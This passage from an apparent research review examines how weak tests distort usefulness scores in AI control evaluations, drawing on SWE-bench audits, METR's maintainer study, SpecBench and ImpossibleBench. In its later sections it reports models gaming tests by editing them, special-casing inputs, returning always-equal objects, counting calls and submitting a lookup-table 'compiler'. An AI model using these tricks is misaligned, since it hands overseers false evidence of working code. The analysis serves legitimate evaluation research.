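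The choice between solutions will also be less reliable than in the example. Zhang and Shrestha built a program that chose between two models' answers using signals such as length and the models' confidence. On average, it was 1.2 points more accurate than the stronger model alone. On coding tasks it was 0.5 points more accurate, a difference that could be due to chance. The 12-point gain in the example therefore illustrates the scoring error, and real gains are likely to be much smaller.

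### Drawing until something passes

The error grows when a protocol keeps sampling until a solution passes the tests. For example, a weaker model might write a correct solution 20% of the time, a wrong solution that passes 10% of the time, and a solution that fails the other 70% of the time.

| Draws allowed | Score | Tasks truly solved | Wrong passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| 2 | 51 | 34 | 17 |
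| 5 | 83 | 55 | 28 |
| 10 | 97 | 65 | 32 |
| No limit | 100 | 67 | 33 |

With five draws, the chance that none passes is 0.7 multiplied by itself five times, or about 17%, so 83% of the tasks pass. Two thirds of the passing draws are correct, which gives 55%. Iyengar proves the general formula. If *a* is the chance that a draw is correct and passes, *q* is the chance that it passes at all, and *N* is the number of draws allowed, then

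tasks truly solved = (a / q) × (1 − (1 − q)^N)

The part in the second pair of brackets is the score. It approaches 100% as *N* grows, but the share of tasks truly solved cannot exceed *a* / *q*, which is two thirds in this example.

The formula applies to tasks of equal difficulty, where one third of passes are wrong however many draws the protocol makes. When difficulty varies, that share rises with the number of draws. Suppose the model's draws are correct 40% of the time on half the tasks and never on the other half, with a wrong pass 10% of the time on all of them. A single draw still gives a score of 30, with 20 of every 100 tasks solved. Five draws give a score of 69 with 39 solved, so 44% of the passes are wrong. Ten draws give 83 with 40 solved, and 52% of the passes are wrong. After five draws the model has solved most of the tasks it can solve, so further draws mainly produce wrong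 passes on the others.

An evaluator who scores with the same tests the protocol uses for selection sees only the rising score. Stroebl and colleagues note that they would not have seen the gap they measured if they had used the original benchmark tests for both selection and scoring.

### Which way the error points

The score counts wrong solutions that pass the tests as successes, so a protocol that removes them appears to lose more usefulness than it does. A protocol that selects for passing adds more of these solutions, which makes it look better than it is. The error equals the number of wrong passes removed or added.

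*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) treats the same problem more generally. It defines a gap between measured and true performance, and suggests also reporting how much that gap has changed from a starting point, to distinguish a faulty measure from one that a system has learned to exploit. In the base case, the untrusted model's gap is 20. Editing reduces it to 8, while keeping the first of two draws that passes increases it to 24. The paper regards a rising score with falling true performance as a sign that a system is optimising the measure at the expense of the task. The editor that added 15 wrong passes produced this pattern, although it had not been trained to raise the score.

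Normalised usefulness behaves a little differently, as the next table shows.

| | Tasks truly solved | Wrong passes | Score | Measured normalised usefulness | True normalised usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted model alone | 30 | 5 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| Random deferral | 54 | 17 | 71 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Deferral of odd-looking code | 59 | 6 | 65 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| Editing (first example) | 59 | 8 | 67 | 0.71 | 0.97 |
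| Untrusted model alone | 60 | 20 | 80 | 1 | 1 |
| Two draws, avoiding special-casing | 72 | 4 | 76 | 0.91 | 1.40 |
| Two draws, keeping the first to pass | 72 | 24 | 96 | 1.36 | 1.40 |

The normalised usefulness of random deferral is exactly right, even though *f* differs greatly between the two models. Random deferral takes 80% of its results from one model and 20% from the other, so it lies four fifths of the way from the second model to the first on both the measured and the true scale. Another protocol's normalised usefulness is right only if the protocol has as many wrong passes as random deferral would have at the same true usefulness. At a true usefulness of 59, random deferral would have 19 or 20 wrong passes but editing has 8, so editing's normalised usefulness is too low.

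Normalising can also hide the advantage of selecting solutions that pass. Keeping the first passing solution from two draws raises the score by 16 points and true usefulness by 12, so the raw score overstates the gain. The normalised score slightly understates it, because wrong solutions that pass also widen the gap between the two models from 30 points to 45.

The examples leave out wrong fails, which are correct solutions that fail the tests. These could make editing appear to reduce usefulness even more, because a rewritten solution is more likely than an untouched one to depart from an incidental choice that the tests require.

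The differences between protocols are larger if wrong passes do harm. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong pass, the untrusted model alone is worth 40, editing 51, deferral of odd-looking code 53, and random deferral only 37. The two resampling protocols solve the same number of tasks, but the one that avoids special-casing is worth 68 and the one that keeps the first passing solution is worth 48. By this measure, editing makes the system 11 points more useful than the untrusted model alone, although the benchmark score falls by 13.

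## What re-grading of passing solutions has found

The examples so far use invented numbers of wrong passes. To measure the real numbers, researchers have rechecked solutions that a benchmark had counted as correct, either by running stronger tests or by reading the code. Most of these audits concern the 500 bug reports in SWE-bench Verified. Each solution is a patch, a set of changes to the project's code. Auditors usually compare it with the reference patch, which the project's developers wrote to fix the same bug.

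Agents do not see the SWE-bench tests while they work, so they have little opportunity to special-case them. Most of the incorrect solutions that auditors find among those that pass are shallow, and their number is a measure of how often ordinary mistakes pass the tests.

### Tests the benchmark did not run

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the bug, so a patch that breaks something elsewhere in the project can pass. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) started with the easiest check, which was to run each project's full set of tests, except those that only check code style, on all 877 passing patches from three agents. They found that 68 patches (7.8%) failed a test that the reference patch passed. One of these was meant to make Django store session data in an older format, but Django's own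 decoder for that format could not read the result. Without the 68 patches, the agents' scores fell by 4.5 points on average.

Some wrong solutions passed because SWE-bench misread the test results, not because the tests were weak. SWE-bench uses a small program to extract the results from the text that the tests print, and *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that this program often made mistakes. For example, when a test's name and result were on different lines, the program could record a line of description as the test's name. Such errors affected the records for 271 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. With a corrected program, 79 patches that had counted as passes on SWE-bench Verified turned out to be failures, as did 64 on SWE-bench Lite, which has 300 tasks.

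Yu and colleagues also had a language model, GPT-4o, locate the files, functions and lines where tests for the bug belonged and then write new tests. Whenever a passing patch and the reference patch gave different results, two of the researchers examined both. In one task, a function that fits a curve to data had to handle missing values. The original test removed values from both variables at once, so it accepted a patch that raised an error when only one variable was missing values.

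The new tests showed that the original tests for 26 SWE-bench Verified tasks were too weak. Agents had produced 584 passing patches for those tasks, and 92 (16%) were wrong. OpenAI had already paid 93 software developers to screen the tasks, but they mainly looked for vague descriptions and tests that reject correct work, which are much easier for a reviewer to notice than missing tests.

Counting both kinds of fault, Yu and colleagues found 345 wrong passes across the two versions of the benchmark. Correcting them changed scores only slightly, but enough to alter some rankings. The leading agent on SWE-bench Verified had scored 55.0%, four tasks ahead of the runner-up at 54.2%. It lost seven passes and the runner-up lost three, so they tied at 53.6%. In all, 11 of 45 agents changed rank.

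### Tests written against deliberate mistakes

An audit in 2026 found far more wrong passes on the same benchmark. The auditors collected every passing patch from the 30 highest-ranked agents at the end of 2025, 11,041 in total. They used a stronger model, GPT-5, to build new tests for each task in these steps:

1. GPT-5 reads the bug report, the reference patch and the original tests, and writes further tests for unusual cases. The reference patch has to pass all of them.
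2. GPT-5 reviews its own tests for demands that the bug report does not make, such as the exact wording of an error message, and relaxes them.
3. A separate program works out which lines of code affect the changed lines or depend on them. If the tests never run some of those lines, GPT-5 receives a list of them and extends the tests.
4. GPT-5 writes up to two "mutants" for the task. A mutant is a patch that is deliberately wrong in some small way but still passes every test so far.
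5. Language models judge whether each mutant really behaves differently from the reference patch, and whether the difference bears on the bug report. When the auditors checked 100 of these judgements on behaviour by hand, they agreed with 98.
6. For each mutant that is really wrong, GPT-5 adds a test that the mutant fails and the reference patch passes. If a mutant turns out to be correct but fails a test, GPT-5 relaxes the test.

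In one task, a program that reads scientific data files was supposed to accept `NO`, the marker for missing data, in any mix of upper and lower case. The reference patch converts the text to upper case before comparing it, while the mutant checks for only two spellings.

```python
if v.upper() == "NO":         # reference patch
if v == "NO" or v == "no":    # mutant
```

The existing tests used only those two spellings, so the mutant passed. A test with `No` tells the two apart.

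The finished tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches, or about one in five. The rejected patches came from 251 of the 500 tasks. Agents' scores fell by an average of 14.6 points. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place, and all 30 agents changed rank.

The mutants account for only 3.3 points of the 14.6-point fall in the average score. The tests from the first two steps lowered it by 10.3 points, and extending them to the lines they had missed lowered it by another 1.0. Most of the fall therefore came from having a capable model write more tests while it could see the reference patch.

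When the auditors ran the UTBoost tests on the same 11,041 patches, only 105 failed, or about 1%. Because the patches were identical, the twentyfold difference comes entirely from the tests. Results also depend on which model writes the tests. On a random sample of 50 tasks, GLM-4.7's tests lowered the average score by 15.9 points, while GPT-5's lowered it by 19.4. A low count of wrong passes may therefore mean only that the tests were weak.

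Harder tasks do not necessarily have better tests. The auditors also re-graded passing patches on 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where the best agent solved only 46%. The new tests rejected at least one passing patch on 97 of those tasks, and the average score fell by 16.5 points.

The auditors read 100 of the rejected patches and classed 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete fixes. Smaller numbers had other faults, such as mishandling empty inputs. In one task, the "Save as new" button in Django's administration pages appeared only for users with permission to change records. It should have depended on permission to add records, because the button creates a new one. An agent's patch required both permissions, so the button was still missing for users who could add records but not change them. The patch passed because the original tests did not include a user with those permissions.

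### When the new tests ask too much

Stronger tests can also reject correct patches. The 2026 auditors inspected their tests for all 500 tasks and found 53 tasks whose tests required some incidental feature of the reference patch. One task was to stop the testing tool pytest from crashing when it displayed certain values. The reference patch happened to shorten the displayed text to 42 characters, and a new test required that limit, although the bug report did not mention length.

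The auditors repaired these tests, and the figures above come from the repaired version. Leaving out all 53 tasks instead gives 1,683 rejected patches, or 15%, and an average fall of 11.2 points. A large number of wrong passes therefore remains even without relying on the repairs.

Other rejections are debatable. One new test supplies a database password as a whole number instead of text, and rejects a patch that does not convert it. The reference patch does convert it, but few people would say that a patch without the conversion fails to solve the task. Shen and colleagues raised the same doubt in their study of code reviewers.

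Wang and colleagues measured how often agents' passing patches behave differently from the reference patches. They used a small model, GPT-4o mini, to write tests that one patch would pass and the other would fail. These tests revealed differences for 29.6% of the 877 passing patches. A difference alone does not make a patch wrong, so the researchers examined 77 of the differing patches by hand, using the bug report, the project's code and all the test results. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not tell for the other 51.

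Half of the 22 wrong patches fixed the reported bug but broke something else. In one case, a mathematics library wrongly reported that coordinates were imaginary. The agent's patch turned off the check entirely in the affected mode, so the library would accept coordinates that really were imaginary. Another six of the 22 fixed the reported bug only for some inputs.

In the 51 undecided cases, however, the bug report did not make clear what the right behaviour was. In one case, a plotting library could not save certain figures to disk. The agent's patch used a common solution, discarding the part of the figure that caused the trouble and leaving it empty when the figure was loaded again. The reference patch kept that part available after loading.

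If the sample is representative, about 11% of all the passing patches are certainly wrong, which inflates the agents' scores by about 6.4 points. If every undecided patch were also wrong, the share would be about 31%. An evaluator can narrow this range only by deciding what each task requires, because the range does not come from sampling error and more data would not help. An evaluator who takes the reference patch as the standard will count many more passing patches as wrong than one who gives agents the benefit of the doubt.

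### What the results imply for f

In the 2026 audit, the auditors re-graded solutions from 29 models that had all used the same simple command-line agent. Their results can therefore be used to estimate *f*, the chance that an incorrect solution passes, for many models under the same conditions.

The estimate assumes that the new tests reject every wrong patch and that neither set of tests rejects a correct one. The percentage points a model loses under the new tests then equal its wrong passes per 100 tasks. *f* is that number divided by the number of tasks per 100 that the model really failed. For example, Claude 4.5 Opus fell from 74.4% to 58.0%, so 16.4 of its 42.0 incorrect solutions per 100 tasks passed the original tests, and its *f* is 39%.

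| Model | Original score | Re-graded score | Share of passes that are wrong | Estimated *f* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 74.4 | 58.0 | 22% | 39% |
| GPT-5 mini | 59.8 | 44.6 | 25% | 27% |
| GPT-5 nano | 34.8 | 22.8 | 34% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 23.2 | 16.8 | 28% | 8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.0 | 5.6 | 30% | 3% |

The share of passes that are wrong is fairly similar for all five models and lowest for the strongest. But *f* rises steeply with the model's ability, probably because most of a weak model's incorrect patches are far from working and fail almost any test, while a strong model's are often nearly right.

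When *f* differs this much between models, the errors in a control evaluation may not cancel. With Claude 4.5 Opus as the untrusted model and GPT-4o as the trusted one, the gap between them is 51.2 points on the original tests and 41.2 on the stronger tests, so wrong passes widen the gap, as in the base case. With GPT-5 mini as the trusted model, the gaps are 14.6 and 13.4 points, so the error is much smaller when the models are closer in ability.

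The software around a model also seems to affect how many wrong passes it produces. Prometheus and OpenHands, two of the 30 leading agents, used GPT-5. Prometheus scored 74.4% and OpenHands 71.8%, but on the stronger tests Prometheus fell to 58.4% and OpenHands only to 61.2%. Prometheus had 80 wrong passes and OpenHands 53. Among so many agents, a few reversals like this would happen by chance. Still, a control protocol is also software around a model, so two protocols that share an untrusted model could also differ in how many wrong passes they produce.

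The original scores of the top 30 all lay within 8.4 points of each other, so small differences in the number of wrong solutions that passed were enough to change their order. The 29 models in the simple agent had scores ranging from 8% to 74%, and none moved more than three places. Weak tests can still separate a strong model from a weak one, but they are much less reliable for choosing between two protocols whose scores differ by a few points, which is the comparison a developer usually has to make.

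### Early checks by hand

The highest published figures come from older audits in which people read the code. In 2022, the developers of an AI system for programming contests checked how often wrong solutions passed the tests in existing datasets. For APPS, a large collection of programming problems, they randomly chose 50 problems for which one of their small models had produced a passing solution, and examined one such solution per problem. They judged 60% of these solutions wrong, even though APPS averaged 21 tests per problem. For HumanEval, the figure was 30%.

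The 60% figure does not apply to strong models. The small model had 10,000 attempts at each APPS problem, and a problem entered the sample if at least one attempt passed. Suppose an incorrect program has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing, and a weak model writes a correct program once in 1,500 attempts. In 3,000 attempts it produces two correct programs and three incorrect ones that pass, so 60% of its passing programs are wrong. With the same tests and the same *f*, a model that is right half the time would produce 1,500 correct programs and one or two incorrect ones that pass in 3,000 attempts, so only about 0.1% of its passing programs would be wrong.

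The sample also favoured problems with poor tests, since a weak model is most likely to pass those by luck. With only 50 solutions, the margin of error is about 14 points either way. A strong model's rate on APPS would not necessarily be close to zero, because its mistakes are more likely to pass the tests. The old figure cannot be converted into a rate for a strong model without another audit.

The same developers added tests to their own dataset by randomly altering existing test inputs, keeping a new input only if 30 correct solutions all gave the same answer for it. This raised the average from 12 tests per problem to 204. They also dropped problems that still had too few tests. With these changes, the share of passing solutions that were wrong fell from 62% to 4%. Another 42% gave correct answers but exceeded the problem's time limit, so nearly half of the passing solutions were still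 wrong if speed is part of the task.

In *SWE-Bench+*, an early manual check of SWE-bench, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) compared 251 passing patches from a GPT-4 agent with the reference patches. Three of the researchers judged each patch independently. They attributed 78 passes (31%) to weak tests. Of these patches, 32 were incorrect, 37 were incomplete and 9 changed different files or functions from the reference patch. On the tasks that later formed SWE-bench Verified, 25 of 112 passing patches (22%) were incorrect or incomplete.

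Aleithan and colleagues set aside another 82 passes (33%) because the bug report or the discussion below it already contained the solution. After both deductions, the agent's score on the full benchmark fell from 12.5% to 4.0%. A patch copied from the bug report is weak evidence of the model's ability, but it may well fix the bug. A control evaluator who wants to measure how much useful work gets done should therefore count it as a success, although such tasks may make the trusted model look more capable than it would be on new ones.

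### What maintainers would accept

A patch can work and still be unacceptable to the people who maintain the project. In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a study of this difference. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified and asked them to review 296 AI-written patches as they normally would. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025 and covered 95 tasks. All but 31 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

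Reviewers are not always consistent, so METR also gave the maintainers 47 patches by human developers that the projects had adopted. The maintainers accepted 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. The models' adjusted scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than their test scores, compared with 35 points lower before the adjustment.

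The maintainers also estimated, as a percentage, how close each patch was to one they would accept. When METR counted every passing patch above 80% as a success, a standard that about 85% of the human patches met, the adjusted scores were again roughly half of the test scores, so the result is not due only to fussiness about final details.

But the 24 points include more than wrong passes, because the maintainers could reject a patch for several reasons. Some rejected patches did not fix the bug or broke other code, and those are wrong passes. Others worked but were too long or did not follow the project's conventions. These patches do what the task asked, so the test result is correct, although someone has to clean up the code.

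The reasons maintainers rejected passing patches varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on many more tasks than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that failed to fix the bug. Maintainers accepted Claude 4 Opus's patches hardly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Claude 4 Opus improved mostly on tasks where Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed the tests and its own patches failed only on code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was considerably weaker than the Anthropic models. Two models with the same gap between test pass rate and maintainer acceptance rate may therefore have very different numbers of wrong solutions that pass the tests.

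The maintainers may also have been wrong about whether the patches worked. They could not run the projects' automatic checks, and they knew that the patches had passed the tests, which may have made them less suspicious of hidden faults. The models had only one attempt and could not respond to comments, as a human contributor normally would. METR does not interpret the gap as a limit on what the models can do, and expects that better instructions would fix many of the quality problems.

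The study also offers some evidence about wrong fails. The maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a valid patch for only one task. On these projects, at least, bad patches seem to pass the tests far more often than good ones fail, so the two errors would not come close to cancelling out.

METR found weak signs that the gap is growing. The models' scores rose more slowly under review than on the tests, by 9.6 points a year, but the standard error was 5.5 points. When METR included only models that were the best available when released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. Five models are too few to show whether passing the tests is becoming a worse guide to acceptable work.

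### Debugging tasks with few wrong passes

On some tasks, passing the tests is a reliable sign of success. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* tests whether language models can repair short programs into which other models have inserted bugs. Programmers with more than five years' experience in Python examined 100 repaired programs that had passed the tests and found no errors, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%.

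For the second check, the researchers sampled 24 passing patches from each of nine models, all different from the original correct program, and submitted them to LeetCode, a website for programming exercises that runs its own hidden tests. Of the 216 patches, 4 were wrong, or 1.85%. Patches identical to the original could not be wrong, so the rate among all passing patches would be lower. If the 1.85% rate held for the whole set of single-line bugs, where the models passed 72% of the tasks on average, *f* would be no more than about 5%. The estimate for Claude 4.5 Opus on SWE-bench Verified is eight times as high.

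The paper suggests that repairs are safer because the model starts from a program that is already almost correct. The tests only have to catch errors the model introduces, and a small repair leaves little room for those. For comparison, it cites a rate of 6.5% when models write programs from scratch for the same family of contest problems. The four wrong patches fit this explanation because they tended to be heavier rewrites. On average, 25% of their edits counted as necessary, compared with 45% for the patches that LeetCode accepted.

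The benchmark's design probably helps too. It includes only bugs that the existing tests detected, and a single-line bug is hard to half-fix. A SWE-bench task often requires changes for several situations, and the tests may cover only one of them. Incomplete fixes made up a third of the rejected patches that the 2026 auditors read. The contest problems also came with tests designed to catch plausible wrong answers. If a control evaluation used small repairs with tests this good, its usefulness score would need little correction, but it would also provide less evidence about the larger, vaguer tasks that developers want to hand over to untrusted models.

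## Experiments on which models produce wrong passes

In an audit of SWE-bench Verified patches, incorrect patches from strong models passed the tests far more often than those from weak models. The agents could not see the tests, so most of their wrong passes were honest mistakes. Other researchers have tested models on shorter and longer programs, or let them read and even change the tests, and some of their results seem to show the opposite trend.

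The experiments disagree partly because they measure different things. The error in the gap between two models depends on how many wrong passes each model has, not on *f* alone. A strong model can have a higher *f* than a weak one but fewer wrong passes, because it produces fewer incorrect solutions.

### Short programs with weak tests

In 2024, Stroebl and colleagues collected solutions to short Python problems from models of very different ability, with at least 200 per model for each HumanEval problem. The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing solutions that failed the paper's larger set of tests. The relationship was roughly linear and held for models from several developers. It was stronger on problems with poor tests, which were common. On 70 of 150 HumanEval problems, more than a tenth of the passing solutions were wrong.

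The researchers read ten of the wrong solutions and described errors consistent with shallow work. One function was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Other solutions failed on an empty list or ran too slowly on large inputs.

The share of passing solutions that are correct is also the highest accuracy a protocol can reach by redrawing solutions until one passes. For many of the models, this limit was below GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy, so redrawing could not make them a substitute for GPT-4o.

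Iyengar's estimates of *f*, published in October 2026, are higher for more capable models. On HumanEval, Vicuna-7B, a small early model, has the lowest estimate (1.5%) and GPT-4o has the highest (31%). Ranking the 17 models by ability gives almost the same order as ranking them by *f*, with a correlation of 0.97. The correlation for ten models on MBPP is 0.95.

Iyengar presents this as a replication, but the HumanEval and MBPP solutions are those Stroebl and colleagues had released. The trend in the share of passes that are wrong and the trend in *f* therefore come from the same data. The independent evidence comes from CodeContests, a set of competition problems on which Iyengar ran 80,403 programs and found the same ordering among three models.

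An invented example shows how both trends can hold at once. Each model attempts 100 tasks, and the tests accept every correct solution.

| | Weak model | Middling model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks truly solved | 20 | 60 | 90 |
| *f* | 5% | 25% | 30% |
| Wrong passes | 4 | 10 | 3 |
| Score | 24 | 70 | 93 |
| Share of passes that are wrong | 17% | 14% | 3% |

From left to right, *f* rises and the share of passes that are wrong falls. The number of wrong passes rises and then falls, because the strong model has only ten incorrect solutions left. (The middling model resembles Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval.)

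The same rise in *f* can leave the measured gap almost unchanged, shrink it or widen it, depending on which two models a control evaluation compares. With the strong model as untrusted and the weak one as trusted, the measured gap is 69 and the true gap is 70. With the strong model as untrusted and the middling one as trusted, the measured gap is 23 and the true gap is 30. With the middling model as untrusted and the weak one as trusted, the measured gap is 46 and the true gap is 40.

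The SWE-bench Verified audit found about 2 wrong passes per 100 tasks for Llama 4 Scout and 16 for Claude 4.5 Opus, which looks like the left half of this table. Even Claude 4.5 Opus failed enough tasks to produce many incorrect patches that could pass. Honest mistakes usually widen the gap on a benchmark this hard and are more likely to shrink it on an easy one.

Iyengar also looked at graders that give a score instead of a verdict. With a fixed passing score, 16 of 19 graders accepted wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model more often than from the 8-billion-parameter version. When Iyengar set the passing score separately for each model, so that 90% of its correct answers passed, the number fell to 9 of 19, which is about what chance would produce. Unit tests have no passing score to adjust, so an evaluator has to measure *f* again for every new model.

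### Large programs with visible tests

In the HumanEval experiments, a model submitted a solution without seeing the test results afterward. A coding agent usually runs the tests, reads the failures and tries again. Zhao and colleagues built SpecBench to study this process. Each of its 30 tasks is to write a whole program from a specification. The programs range from a parser for the JSON data format (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000 lines). On average, a task has 59 visible tests of single features and 93 held-out tests that combine features. The reference version passes both sets.

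SpecBench scores a program by its gap, the share of visible tests it passes minus the share of held-out tests it passes. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, so the differences between models appeared mainly in the held-out results. Zhao and colleagues found larger gaps in models that scored lower on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam. Strong models also had gaps. In a comparison of ways to organise repeated attempts, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6 had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points.

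The gap also grew with program size. The 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference version. The largest gap was 21 points on programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points on programs over 25,000. Length predicts the gap only roughly, because some short programs have parts that interact in difficult ways. Still, the number of such interactions tends to grow much faster than the number of features, and the visible tests check only features.

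Zhao and colleagues count the gap as reward hacking because the specification already required the features to work together. In their view, an agent that stops when the visible tests pass has not satisfied the user. When they added visible tests that combined features, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9. This supports their view, since the agent could evidently do much of the missing work when the tests required it.

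Other results look more like a lack of ability. The same change raised the gap on the C compiler task by 25 points but hardly affected several other tasks. Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare. Far more programs missed unusual cases or had features that worked separately but not together, and weaker models wrote more programs with the second problem. In one case that the researchers do not regard as deliberate, a database program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones, because its code for grouping rows could not find columns from a joined table.

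The size of a gap does not indicate its cause. The database program had a gap of 65 points with no sign of cheating, while the "compiler" that looked up stored results had a gap of 97 points. SpecBench mostly measures shallow work, and its main result is that weak models do more of it.

The lookup-table compiler also shows how selection can favour a cheat. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search program kept the lookup table instead because it passed 97% of the visible tests, though it passed none of the held-out ones. A control protocol that picks the solution with the best visible test results would make the same choice.

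If a control evaluation used only the visible tests on tasks like these, the trusted and untrusted models would both score close to 100%, and the weaker model would have more wrong passes. Normalising would not recover the gap between their scores. The errors cancel when the two models have equal values of *f*, and here the values would be nearly equal, but *f* would be so close to *s* that the remaining difference between the scores would be mostly noise.

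### Tasks that only a cheat can pass

Shallow work and cheating are hard to tell apart when an honest attempt might pass the tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by making the tests contradict the task, so an honest attempt can't pass. It uses 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems. A language model changed the tests in one of two ways. In the one-off version, it altered a single expected answer, for example requiring a function to return 3 when it should return 2. In the conflicting version, it added a second test that required a different answer for the same input.

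The researchers kept only the SWE-bench tasks where both the reference patch and an empty patch failed the new tests. The model could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times, with feedback on each failure. The researchers instructed it not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the task. Since no correct solution can pass, a model's pass rate on these tasks is both its cheating rate and its *f*.

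On the one-off SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time, Claude Sonnet 3.7 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 54%, Claude Sonnet 4 48% and OpenAI's o3 39%. More capable models generally cheated more, but the two newer Claude models cheated less than Sonnet 3.7. The kind of task mattered more than the model, as GPT-5 cheated only 2.9% of the time on the one-off LiveCodeBench problems.

On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models mostly edited the tests. GPT-5 and o3 also used special-casing and less obvious tricks, such as returning an object that compares equal to any string, or counting calls so that the same input gives a different answer the second time. Making the tests read-only therefore worked particularly well against Opus 4.1.

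The wording of the instructions could change which of two models cheated more. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85% of the time when the prompt only asked them to follow the specification and leave the tests alone. Under the strict prompt, GPT-5's rate fell to 1% and o3's to 33%. Letting models hand the task back to a human also lowered GPT-5's cheating on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, from 54% to 9%, but had much less effect on Opus 4.1, which had started at about the same rate. In a control evaluation, the prompt could therefore determine whether the trusted or the untrusted model has more wrong passes.

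Prompts sometimes have smaller effects. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), seven agents worked on machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts and took them in 57.1% of runs. A prompt that stressed valid methods reduced that rate by only 6.2 percentage points.

Some ImpossibleBench tasks had unintended faults. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reused the SWE-bench tasks but left out 54 of the 348 one-off tasks and 66 of the 348 conflicting tasks because the changed test file was broken, for example because it would not compile. The original rates include such tasks, and it is unclear whether these tasks made the rates too high or too low.

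A larger limitation is that few tests in ordinary benchmarks contradict the task, so an honest attempt can succeed. The cheating rates therefore mainly show what a model does when honest attempts keep failing and it can access the tests. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero, so the rates do not apply to SWE-bench Verified, where evaluators normally hide the tests.

Newer models still cheat on tasks of this kind. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports 600 attempts at impossible coding tasks by five models in September and October 2026. The models fell into two distinct groups. GPT-5.6 cheated in 86% of its attempts, although it had never endorsed a shortcut in a separate set of written dilemmas. Across all the models, answers to the dilemmas poorly predicted how often a model cheated.

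### Shortcuts where honest work would succeed

In most control evaluations, the model could solve the task honestly but may find an easier shortcut. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models under these conditions. The tasks take several steps, such as cleaning data and training a model on it, searching large log files, or making a program faster. The shortcuts, such as reading the scoring script, are ones that real test environments often leave open. Thaman scored correctness with hidden checks and separately used the logs to decide whether a run involved an exploit.

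| Model | Tasks solved | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |

Ability does not explain these differences. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 solved almost the same share of tasks, but Thaman found no exploits by Opus 4.5 on the standard tasks and found them in more than a tenth of o3's runs.

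Training better explains the differences in exploit rates. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero started as the same base model. DeepSeek trained V3 mainly on examples of good answers, and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for attempts that score well. R1-Zero's exploit rate was more than 20 times V3's, and it was higher in all four families of tasks. The two training processes also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

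Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, made the same comparison for four pairs of models in eight settings, two of which were LiveCodeBench problems with one wrong test. In each pair, the model with more reinforcement learning for reasoning exploited its task 32% to 170% more often. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. One reason for the larger increase in coding may be that developers often use coding tasks for this training.

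The amount of reinforcement learning does not fully explain how often a model cheats, because developers also train models not to cheat. Thaman attributes the low rates of the Claude 4.5 models to broader training in safety and helpfulness. Rankings of developers also differ between studies. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had one of the highest cheating rates in ImpossibleBench, but Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that it and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest average rates of the frontier models they tested.

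The harder versions of Thaman's tasks had more data, tighter limits and additional checks, but the same shortcuts. A typical honest solution took 23 tool calls instead of 12. Every model in the table had a higher exploit rate on the harder versions. The increase for Claude Opus 4.5 is too small to be reliable by itself, but none of the 13 models had a lower rate, which is very unlikely to have happened by chance. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) tested eight coding models on twenty tasks and also found that more of the models tended to attempt exploits on harder tasks.

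Zhong and colleagues found the opposite in ImpossibleBench, where models cheated more on tasks that were easier in their original form. The two results are consistent if a model compares the effort of honest work with the effort of cheating. Thaman made honest work harder without changing the shortcuts. In ImpossibleBench, honest work fails on every task, so difficulty can only affect how much effort cheating takes. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a model may need longer to understand a complicated project, even just to get past the tests.

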